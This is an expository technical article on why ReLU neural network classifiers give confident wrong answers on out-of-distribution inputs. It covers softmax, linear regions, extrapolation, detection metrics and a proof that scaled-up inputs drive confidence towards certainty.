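# Why ReLU networks make confident errors on out-of-distribution inputs

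## Classifiers, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier also gives each answer a confidence percentage, which users commonly read as the chance that the answer is right. On inputs unlike the training data, this percentage can be high even when the answer is wrong. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports an example. A network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then given photographs of house numbers, which fit none of those classes. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs from the ten classes, 80% on the house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images,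 but by far too little for anyone reading a single answer to notice.

### From pixels to a percentage

A CIFAR-10 photograph reaches the network as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the total *t* through a fixed function, which in a ReLU network is max(0, *t*). If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the total unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Each later hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. Because every hidden unit outputs either its total or zero, the whole network computes a function made up of linear pieces, which the next section describes.

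The outputs of the last hidden layer are the features. From them the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, again as a weighted sum plus an offset. The softmax function then converts the *K* logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of −50, −51 and −52 give exactly the same percentages, because the common factor cancels and only the differences between logits matter. Even if three very low logits indicate that the input resembles none of the classes, softmax discards that information. The probabilities of the listed classes must add up to one, which leaves no share for an answer outside the list. With ten classes, confidence cannot fall below 10%, and it gets that low only if all ten logits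 tie.

Logits are rarely equal, and a small lead for one of them produces high confidence. If nine of ten logits are equal, the tenth must be about 3.6 higher to reach 80% confidence, 5.1 higher to reach 95% and 6.8 higher to reach 99%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes the rarity of near-uniform outputs on unfamiliar inputs to the fast growth of the exponential function.

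Training does not correct for this. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. House numbers are not among those examples, so the loss does not penalise a confident answer to one. It is therefore safest to read a softmax output as the probabilities of the ten classes, assuming that the input belongs to one of them and resembles the training photographs.

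### What counts as out-of-distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) formally defines it as any input outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs to which that distribution gives any weight. This definition is very broad, and the literature uses the term for situations that have little in common.

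An otherwise ordinary input can have extreme values, for example if someone multiplies every number in it by fifty. A valid image can't have such values because pixel values have a maximum, but a laboratory reading entered in the wrong unit can. The best-known theorem about ReLU networks and confidence concerns inputs scaled up in this way.

Most experiments use a different image collection instead. OpenOOD, the standard benchmark, pairs each training collection with several others and sorts them by how closely they resemble it. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes the benchmark's near-OOD images as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance, and its far-OOD images as more different. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*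 (2026), house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-100, which has the same format but different classes, is near-OOD. A new class close to a known one, such as a bus when the nearest known class is "truck", is the harder test and probably the more common one in real use.

Inputs that produce high confidence can also be found by deliberate search. The search starts from any image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises confidence. Hein and colleagues ran 200 steps of this search from noise images, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network reached 100.0%. This proves that meaningless images classified with high confidence exist close to ordinary noise, but it doesn't measure how often a camera would produce such images.

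*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift, where a new category appears, from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but the inputs change in some other way. A driving system trained on daytime images without bicycles faces semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle and covariate shift when it operates at night. It should decline to classify the bicycle, because none of its labels is correct, but it should still recognize a car at night. For this reason, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat new classes as the main target of detection, though they allow that a medical classifier may have good reason to reject any input that differs from its training data.

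Benchmarks do not separate covariate shift from semantic shift. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* equates far OOD with covariate shift and near OOD with semantic shift, while Krumpl and colleagues treat both as semantic shifts that differ in degree. Images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both object and style, so a good result on them does not show which difference the network responded to. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) also found, in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that several names refer to much the same problem. In "open-set recognition", for example, experimenters usually withhold some classes of a single dataset during training, then test on all its classes.

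### The training manifold

Saying that an input is unlike the training data requires some picture of where the training data lie. Nearly every way of filling in 3,072 pixel values looks like static, and the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is not a natural photograph, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out. The usual picture is that familiar images lie on or near the training manifold, a thin, curved set within the space of all possible inputs. A manifold looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. For photographs, those directions might include pose and lighting.

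In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. On a *d*-dimensional sheet, the number of neighbours within radius *r* grows like $r^d$, so the distances to the nearest few points give an estimate of *d*. The estimates were 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10. As a check, they applied the method to synthetic dog pictures from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

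Images may lie on several separate sheets rather than one. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argued that these sheets differ in dimension and correspond roughly to classes. A typical generative model maps a connected cloud of noise continuously to images, so it cannot leave a clean gap between classes. Training a separate model for each class, with the same total computation, improved image quality on most of the datasets tested. Splitting the data at random instead of by class did not bring the same gain.

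All of this remains an assumption. Pope and colleagues called the hypothesis controversial, and later work has weakened the measurements behind it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that common estimators underestimate the true dimension, by a margin that grows drastically as that dimension rises. It also proved that the dimension of data cannot increase as the data passes through the layers of an ordinary network, although published estimates regularly show an increase. The second result concerns activations inside networks, not raw photographs, but the bias affects both, so the estimate of 43 is best treated as low. *Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) examined what noisy data can justify without first assuming a manifold, and concluded that inference about the whole support needs an extra condition from outside the data.

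Most explanations for confident errors require only that the training examples fill a tiny part of the input space, not that they lie on a manifold in the strict sense. None of these objections applies to that weaker requirement.

### Two ways of being unsure

A classifier may be uncertain because the data are ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Heads and tails are equally likely before a fair toss, and studying the coin will not improve the prediction. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find the answer in a dictionary. Uncertainty that more knowledge can remove is called epistemic. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a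 blurred photograph that could show either animal raises aleatoric uncertainty, while an image of a house number raises epistemic uncertainty. A single set of softmax probabilities does not show which kind is present.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding a second measurement may cleanly separate classes that overlap on the first, which removes the supposedly "irreducible" ambiguity. The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes also has a flaw that matters for OOD inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where labels are coin flips. In region 1, a hidden bit determines the label. Uncertainty about region 1 stays at exactly one bit no matter how many examples come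 from region 0, but a single labelled example from region 1 removes it. If a small share η of the training data comes from region 1, the number of training examples needed grows as 1/η.

Young's construction is deliberately extreme because its familiar data carry no information about the other region, whereas a network trained on real photographs of trucks presumably learns something about buses. The construction still explains why adding more images of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10 is a poor remedy for confident predictions on images of house numbers.

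Calibration differs from this kind of caution, though people easily confuse the two. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. Yang and colleagues stress that calibration concerns only familiar data. On familiar test photographs, the network of Hein and colleagues was right 91.1% of the time with an average confidence of 94.9%, so it was overconfident by less than four points. On house numbers, its average confidence was 80%, although none of its answers could be right. Closing the gap on the photographs would do little to fix the overconfidence on house numbers.

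### AUROC and FPR95

High confidence on OOD inputs would do less harm if confidence on familiar inputs were reliably even higher, because a threshold could then separate the two groups. Confidence used this way is a detection score, a number computed for each input and compared with a threshold. Researchers commonly use two measures of how well a score separates the groups, and ten inputs are enough to illustrate both.

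| Inputs | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Five familiar | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Five OOD | 0.96, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD one. The familiar input has the higher confidence in 20 of the 25 pairs here, so AUROC is 80%. Scoring inputs at random would give 50% on average.

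FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar inputs, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.60. Three of the five OOD inputs pass it, so FPR95 is 60%. Most of that 60% is due to the one hard familiar photograph. If it had scored 0.92, the threshold could have been 0.90 and FPR95 would have been 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 80% to 88%.

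Both measures depend only on how the inputs are ranked by confidence. If all ten confidences were squeezed into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 in the same order, neither figure would change, even though the classifier would now be nearly certain about every OOD input. Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are, which matters a good deal to anyone running a real system.

The 2018 CIFAR-10 network's confidence separated house numbers from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 78.3%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted more than three quarters of the house numbers. The AUROC was almost the same, 85.6%, for CIFAR-100 images, which are supposedly harder to separate.

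Newer detectors have improved most on far inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, instead of a classifier's own confidence. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, it reports an FPR95 of 0.00% on handwritten digits and 37.26% on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet, it reports 18.17% on textures and 60.90% on NINCO, a near-OOD collection. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, also reports better results on far inputs, with the GRAM detector reaching an AUROC of 99.99% on the dataset's extreme OOD images and 88.13% on its near ones.

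### Early findings

Confident errors first drew wide attention through images produced by a search. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept any image that raised a network's confidence in some class above the previous record. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced static that a ReLU network for handwritten digits labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was only 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 99% or more. Replacing independent pixels with regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, raised the median to 88.11%.

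They then retrained the networks with an additional class for fooling images. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not make the digit network harder to fool. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence on newly evolved images to 11.7%. Their leading explanation was that a classifier divides up the entire input space, so the region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the part the training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region could then score highly without resembling any training example.

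Hendrycks and Gimpel tested inputs that had not been optimised, and their results were more encouraging than those for fooling images. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but genuine digits mostly scored higher, and the AUROC for separating the two was 90%. A CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 95%. These networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so misleadingly high confidence is not peculiar to ReLU.

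The separation was weakest where the OOD inputs were close to the training data. A grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on weblogs, with an AUROC of only 61%. Still, a score that ranks scenes below familiar photographs 95% of the time carries some information about unfamiliarity. This finding counts against the view, which remained common for years afterwards, that softmax confidence is unsuited to capturing epistemic uncertainty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects statements of that view by researchers. The view is sound as a warning against taking the percentage at face value.

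Improving classifiers' accuracy has not solved the problem. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of one ReLU network, ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, using 21 detection methods and eight OOD datasets. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard recipe. Above that, more accurate versions were on average slightly worse at telling OOD inputs from familiar ones.

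## How a ReLU network extends its linear pieces beyond the data

For any single input, a ReLU network reduces to one matrix multiplication and one addition. The input space is divided into finitely many regions, and the network applies the same matrix to every input in a region. Training adjusts the matrices of the regions that contain examples. An unfamiliar input often falls in a region with no examples, and the network still applies that region's matrix.

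### The affine form

For a given input, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying each hidden unit's total by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. In a network with one hidden layer, let $W_1$ and $b_1$ be the weights and offsets of the hidden units, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ those of the logits. Let $\Sigma(x)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

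$$f(x) = W_2\,\Sigma(x)\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = V(x)\,x + a(x),$$

where $V(x) = W_2\,\Sigma(x)\,W_1$ and $a(x) = W_2\,\Sigma(x)\,b_1 + b_2$. A map of this kind, a matrix times the input plus a constant vector, is affine. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, $V$ has ten rows, one per class, and 3,072 columns, one per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which one class's logit changes as one pixel value rises.

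Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, call the zeros and ones a binary mask and extend the formula one layer at a time. With two hidden layers it becomes

$$V = W_3\,\Sigma_2\,W_2\,\Sigma_1\,W_1, \qquad a = W_3\,\Sigma_2\,(W_2\,\Sigma_1\,b_1 + b_2) + b_3.$$

All of the network's nonlinearity comes from the masks. Two inputs that activate the same units have the same $V$ and $a$, however far apart they are.

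Hein and colleagues point out that the formula also covers most parts of an ordinary image classifier. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are already linear, and max pooling only adds more places where the function can bend. In a leaky ReLU network, an off unit outputs a small multiple of its total instead of zero, so that multiple replaces the zeros in $\Sigma$.

### Linear regions

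The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. The total of a unit in the first hidden layer is an affine function of the input, so a flat boundary separates the inputs that turn the unit on from those that don't. The boundary is a line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane if there are more, and each side of it is a half-space. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the total of each second-layer unit is also an affine function of the input, so it contributes another half-space, and the same goes for later layers. Each region of a network with $N$ hidden units is therefore an intersection of $N$ half-spaces.

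Half-spaces and their intersections are convex, meaning that each contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The number of regions is finite because $N$ units can form at most $2^N$ patterns. Neighbouring pieces join without a jump because a unit's output is zero where it switches.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small example of how a second layer divides the regions of the first. The network has inputs $x$ and $y$ and two hidden layers of three units each. For one activation pattern, the first layer requires $x$ and $y$ to be positive, and the second also requires $y > x$. The resulting region is the wedge between the diagonal and the vertical axis, where the network outputs $-x$. The network has seven activation patterns, but its function has only three different affine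 pieces because several patterns give the same formula.

For this reason, the number of linear regions depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, some based on activation patterns and some on the function alone. Under all six, counting the regions exactly is computationally intractable for large networks, even those with a single hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The explanations of confident errors require only that the regions be convex and finite in number, so they do not depend on the count.

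### A network with three hidden units

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and three classes is small enough to write out in full. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \qquad h_3 = \max(0, -x_1 - x_2),$$

and each class's logit is three times the matching unit. The training examples form three tight clusters, one per class, near (1, −0.5), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5). At each centre one unit outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the logits are 3, 0 and 0 in some order, and the network gives the correct class 91% confidence. These weights do not come from a training run, but they classify all three clusters correctly.

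The three totals $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1-x_2$ add up to zero, so they cannot all have the same sign. This leaves six patterns, each with one or two units on. At the origin all three units are off, so under a strict definition that single point is a seventh region.

| Region | Units on | Inputs | Logits | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $x_2 \le 0 \le x_1 + x_2$ | $(3x_1,\ 0,\ 0)$ | near (1, −0.5) |
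| B | 1 and 2 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $(3x_1,\ 3x_2,\ 0)$ | none |
| C | 2 | $x_1 \le 0 \le x_1 + x_2$ | $(0,\ 3x_2,\ 0)$ | near (−0.5, 1) |
| D | 2 and 3 | $x_2 > 0,\ x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | $(0,\ 3x_2,\ -3x_1-3x_2)$ | none |
| E | 3 | $x_1 \le 0,\ x_2 \le 0$ | $(0,\ 0,\ -3x_1-3x_2)$ | near (−0.5, −0.5) |
| F | 1 and 3 | $x_1 > 0,\ x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | $(3x_1,\ 0,\ -3x_1-3x_2)$ | none |

The regions are six wedges that meet at the origin. With no offsets, $a$ is zero everywhere, and $V$ comes from keeping the rows of the units that are on and multiplying them by three. For regions A and B this gives

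$$V_A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column of $V_A$ is zero, so within region A $x_2$ does not affect the logits, and many different inputs have identical features.

Region B contains no training examples, but the network computes logits there the same way as everywhere else, with no step that flags unusual inputs. At (2, 1) the logits are 6, 3 and 0, and the confidence in class 1 is 95%, higher than at the centre of any training cluster.

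All six wedges are outer regions, meaning they extend to infinity. Without offsets, doubling an input doubles every unit's total but doesn't change its sign, so the network applies the same matrix however far out the input moves in that direction. Offsets can create bounded regions. For example, a fourth unit, $h_4 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, would switch on along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. This line cuts across regions A, B and C, raising the number of regions from six to nine. One of the nine, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), is bounded.

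Hein and colleagues prove that, whatever the offsets, a straight path outwards eventually enters a region and never leaves it. Regions are convex, so the path cannot return to one it has left. Because there are finitely many regions and the path is infinitely long, it must eventually stay in one of them. From there on, the logits change at constant rates along the path, and the next section shows why this usually drives confidence towards 100%.

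### What the training data fixes

The maps on neighbouring regions can determine the map on a region without training examples. Region B shares the positive $x_1$ axis with region A and the positive $x_2$ axis with region C. Since the pieces must meet without a jump, the map on B has to agree with $V_A$ along the $x_1$ axis and with $V_C$ along the $x_2$ axis, which fixes both columns of $V_B$. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the general rule that the maps on two neighbours of a region determine the map on that region if their boundaries with it are not parallel.

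The rule assumes that the region contains no further bends, which the data cannot guarantee. At (2, 2), the original network ties classes 1 and 2 at about 50% each. If the fourth unit adds 20 times its output to the logit of class 3, the enlarged network gives class 3 more than 99.99% at the same point. Both networks give the same outputs on the training data, because $x_1 + x_2$ stays near 0.5 or below in all three clusters and the fourth unit is off for every example. Small changes to the unit's weights therefore don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and training on the data cannot correct them. Only something other than the data, such as a penalty on large weights, would reduce the unit's influence.

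Experiments with one input show the same division between what data fixes and what it leaves open. In this case, the linear regions are intervals, and their boundaries are points where the graph bends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks with one layer of twelve hidden units to the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. They counted a bend as usable if the slope changed by more than 0.05 there. The networks had 10, 10, 11 and 12 usable bends respectively, while the error fell from 0.399 with 5 points to 0.052 with 150. Twelve is the maximum, since each unit can supply one bend. Most of the roughly eightfold improvement therefore came from better placement of the bends.

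Better placement cannot remove the error completely. Between $a$ and $b$, the straight line through the two ends of the curve $x^2$ lies above it by $(x-a)(b-x)$. This gap is greatest in the middle, where it equals $h^2/4$ for an interval of width $h$. Lowering the line by half that amount reduces the maximum error to $h^2/8$, the smallest possible for a straight piece. Halving the width of the pieces therefore cuts this minimum to a quarter. Rocha and colleagues compared this limit with 24 trained networks of eight widths and found that the networks' largest errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times as high. These errors are small enough to ignore inside the data, but outside it there are no examples to train the network to bend again, so the last piece continues in a straight line.

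### Beyond the last data point

The slope of $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the edge of the data, is 6. If a fitted network's last piece has about that slope, its output beyond the data is roughly $6x - 9$. The error is then $x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2$, the square of the distance from the edge. The network returns about 27 instead of 36 at $x = 6$, and about 1,191 instead of 40,000 at $x = 200$.

The data alone does not require a slope of 6. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, notes that if a network has more hidden units than there are data points, infinitely many settings of its weights fit the points exactly. Hanin then identifies which of these fits have the smallest sum of squared weights, for networks with one input, one hidden layer and an additional straight-line term whose weights are left out of that sum. Between data points, several different curves can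 tie for the minimum. Beyond the last two points, the only minimum is the straight line through both of them.

For 25 evenly spaced points on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, that line has a slope of 5.75, and for 150 points, 5.96. Both values are consistent with the slope of about 6, but they do not prove that ordinary training produces that line. Hanin considered it plausible that gradient descent with a vanishing weight penalty would find the smallest-weight fits, but left the question open.

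If the target function consists of straight pieces, extending the last one can be exactly right. The function $|x|$ equals $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, so two hidden units can represent it exactly. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers this function and extrapolates with essentially no error. But the training data must include every corner of the target. A network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it cannot learn the other 47 from data that covers only three.

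They use this contrast to argue that failure depends on what a network can represent, since insufficient data or poor optimisation would also cause trouble on $|x|$. The argument is convincing for one-dimensional curves, but success on $|x|$ is not automatic. In earlier experiments in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), networks extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of several inputs correctly only with suitable training settings.

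### How soon a trained network becomes linear

The convexity argument shows that a ReLU network is eventually affine along any straight line, but this could happen only at a million times the range of the data. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly the network approaches linearity. As $t$ grows along the ray of points $tv$ from the origin in a direction $v$, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant $\beta_v$, and the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The constant depends on the training data and the direction, so the network can rise along one ray and fall along another.

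The rate reflects how hidden units switch. At the point $tv$, a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$ has input $t\,(w \cdot v) + b$, which changes sign at most once, at $t = -b/(w \cdot v)$. Only units with $|w \cdot v| < |b|/t$ can still switch beyond a given $t$. With randomly drawn weights, the share of such units falls in proportion to $1/t$.

The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns by infinitesimally small gradient steps. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many regions, so the convexity argument does not cover it and the theorem is a separate result. Squared loss is the usual choice for predicting numbers, but classifiers normally train with cross-entropy. For an ordinary classifier, the architecture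 guarantees that the logits eventually become linear as inputs move away from the data, but the theorem does not establish how far away this happens.

Experiments from the same 2020 paper suggest that, in practice, networks become nearly linear along most directions almost as soon as the training data ends. Xu and colleagues trained networks with more than 2,000 combinations of target, data and settings, including deeper and narrower networks than the theorem allows. For each one, they chose 5,000 random directions, sampled the output along each from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit by $R^2$, which equals 1 when the line is perfect. In the main text they report that $R^2$ was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they give the more careful figure of over 96% of cases. A threshold of 0.99 is demanding, since a straight line fitted to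 $x^2$ over a comparable stretch has an $R^2$ of about 0.95.

Linear behaviour is correct when the target is linear, but the network still has to learn the right slope in every direction. A second theorem in the paper shows that, under the same idealised conditions, the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution extends from the origin in every direction. In the experiments, errors were much larger if one input was always 0.1 in the training data, or if some inputs were always positive. The paper compares this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing. Photographs in general are far from meeting the condition, because the training images lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

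### Smooth activations

Many newer networks use smooth activation functions in place of ReLU, so their outputs have no exact linear pieces. Far from the data, their outputs depend on how the activation function behaves for very large positive and negative inputs. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved that along any ray, a ReLU network of any fixed depth approaches an affine function, and a network of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, approaches a constant. Because the proof uses only the activation function's behavior at its two extremes, they extend the ReLU result to functions that converge to ReLU at both ends, such as Swish.

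GELU, which is standard in many transformers, also belongs to this group. It multiplies a unit's total $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For large positive totals the result is almost exactly $t$, and for large negative ones it is almost zero. Since a single unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, one might expect a GELU network to do the same. But hidden units can have input weights of either sign, and the sum of two opposite units is

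$$\text{GELU}(x) + \text{GELU}(-x) = x\,\bigl(2\,\Phi(x) - 1\bigr),$$

which approaches $|x|$ in both directions.

Rocha and colleagues measured how a network of 64 GELU units, trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, behaves outside that range. The 34 units with positive input weights were active far to the right of the data, and the 30 with negative weights were active far to the left. The network's slope was 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left. It returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and about 1,180 at $x = -200$, while the target at both is 40,000. The straight line $6x - 9$ would give a similar value at $x = 200$, so smoothing the corner of the activation function made little difference at that distance. Nearer the data, as far as $x = 6$, the GELU network followed the curve better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

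Across several widths and random starts, the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides. The exception ended with only positive input weights, so its output on the left returned to a constant. It also had the worst fit of the networks of its width. These measurements come from small regression networks with one input, and the paper limits its account to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers.

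Sigmoid units behave differently because their output, $1/(1 + e^{-t})$, stays between 0 and 1. As the input moves away from the data, the units level off one after another near one of these limits. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that the output of a sigmoid or tanh network with one input and one output approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side of the training interval. This constant can differ from the last value in the data. In the experiment on $x^2$, the sigmoid network's output was 9 at both ends of the interval, but it kept rising beyond them and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These levels depend on which units approach 1 on each side and on their output weights.

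Rocha and colleagues describe the sigmoid network's error as bounded, which is true for a target that also levels off but not for $x^2$, which grows without limit. At $x = 200$, the sigmoid network outputs about 20 when the true value is 40,000, so its error is even larger than the ReLU network's. In a classifier, sigmoid units in the last hidden layer keep the logits within fixed limits however far the input moves. These limits prevent the classifier from approaching certainty, but it can still be very confident because one logit only has to exceed the others by a small amount.

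Networks with other activation functions can extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target function. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other functions. Networks that square each unit's weighted sum extrapolated a quadratic correctly with two layers but failed with four, because repeated squaring produces higher powers of the input.

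## Why confidence approaches certainty as an input is scaled up

Once a straight path away from the data has entered its last linear region, one logit usually rises faster than the others. Its lead then grows without limit, and softmax turns that lead into a probability close to 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for inputs scaled up from the origin. Suppose that the matrix $V$ has no two identical rows in any region, and multiply every number in an input $x$ by a factor $\alpha$. Then for almost any $x$ there is a class $k$ with

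$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

Nothing in the theorem depends on the training data or the training method, and nothing in it makes class $k$ the right answer.

### The proof

Once $\alpha$ is large enough, $\alpha x$ stays in one outer region with a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. Write $v_k$ for row $k$ of $V$. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

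so $v_k \cdot x$ is the rate at which that logit grows. Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest rate. Its lead over another class $l$ is

$$f_{k^*}(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l).$$

The first term is positive and grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second is constant. If the second term is negative, class $k^*$ starts behind but moves ahead once $\alpha$ is large enough.

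Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_{k^*}}$ gives

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{-(f_{k^*}(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x))}}.$$

As the top logit's leads over the other logits grow, every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. If the smallest lead grows at rate $g$, each further increase of $4.6/g$ in the scaling factor $\alpha$ cuts the gap between the confidence and 1 by a factor of about 100.

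The words "almost any" exclude ties, in which two classes grow at the same rate because $(v_k - v_l)\cdot x = 0$. If the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane through the origin. There are finitely many such hyperplanes because there are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one. The condition on $V$ rules out identical rows, which would make the classes tie everywhere in the region.

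Hein and colleagues found it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break the condition unless its output was constant. The output can be constant in an outer region of a very small network, where every unit of some layer may be off. $V$ is then zero and the logits stop changing. The condition is also stronger than the proof requires. Rows can be identical if they belong to classes whose logits grow more slowly than the fastest, because only the fastest-growing logit has to be unique.

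### Confidence in the three-unit network

The three-unit network from the previous section has no offsets, so multiplying an input by $\alpha$ multiplies all its logits by $\alpha$. Along the ray through the training cluster at (1, −0.5), the logits are $3\alpha$, 0 and 0. Along the ray through (1, 1), the logits for classes 1 and 2 are both $3\alpha$.

| Factor | Along (1, −0.5) | Along (1, 0.9) | Along (1, 1) |
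|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 55.8% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 64.5% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 76.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 50.0% |

The first ray lies in region A, where the second and third rows of $V$ are both zero. This violates the condition as stated, but class 1 is still the only leading class, so its probability tends to 1. On the diagonal the limit is one half, because scaling doesn't break the tie. The middle column shows that a small move off the diagonal is enough to leave this exceptional set. The network is close to undecided at (1, 0.9) but 99.2% confident in class 1 at (16, 14.4).

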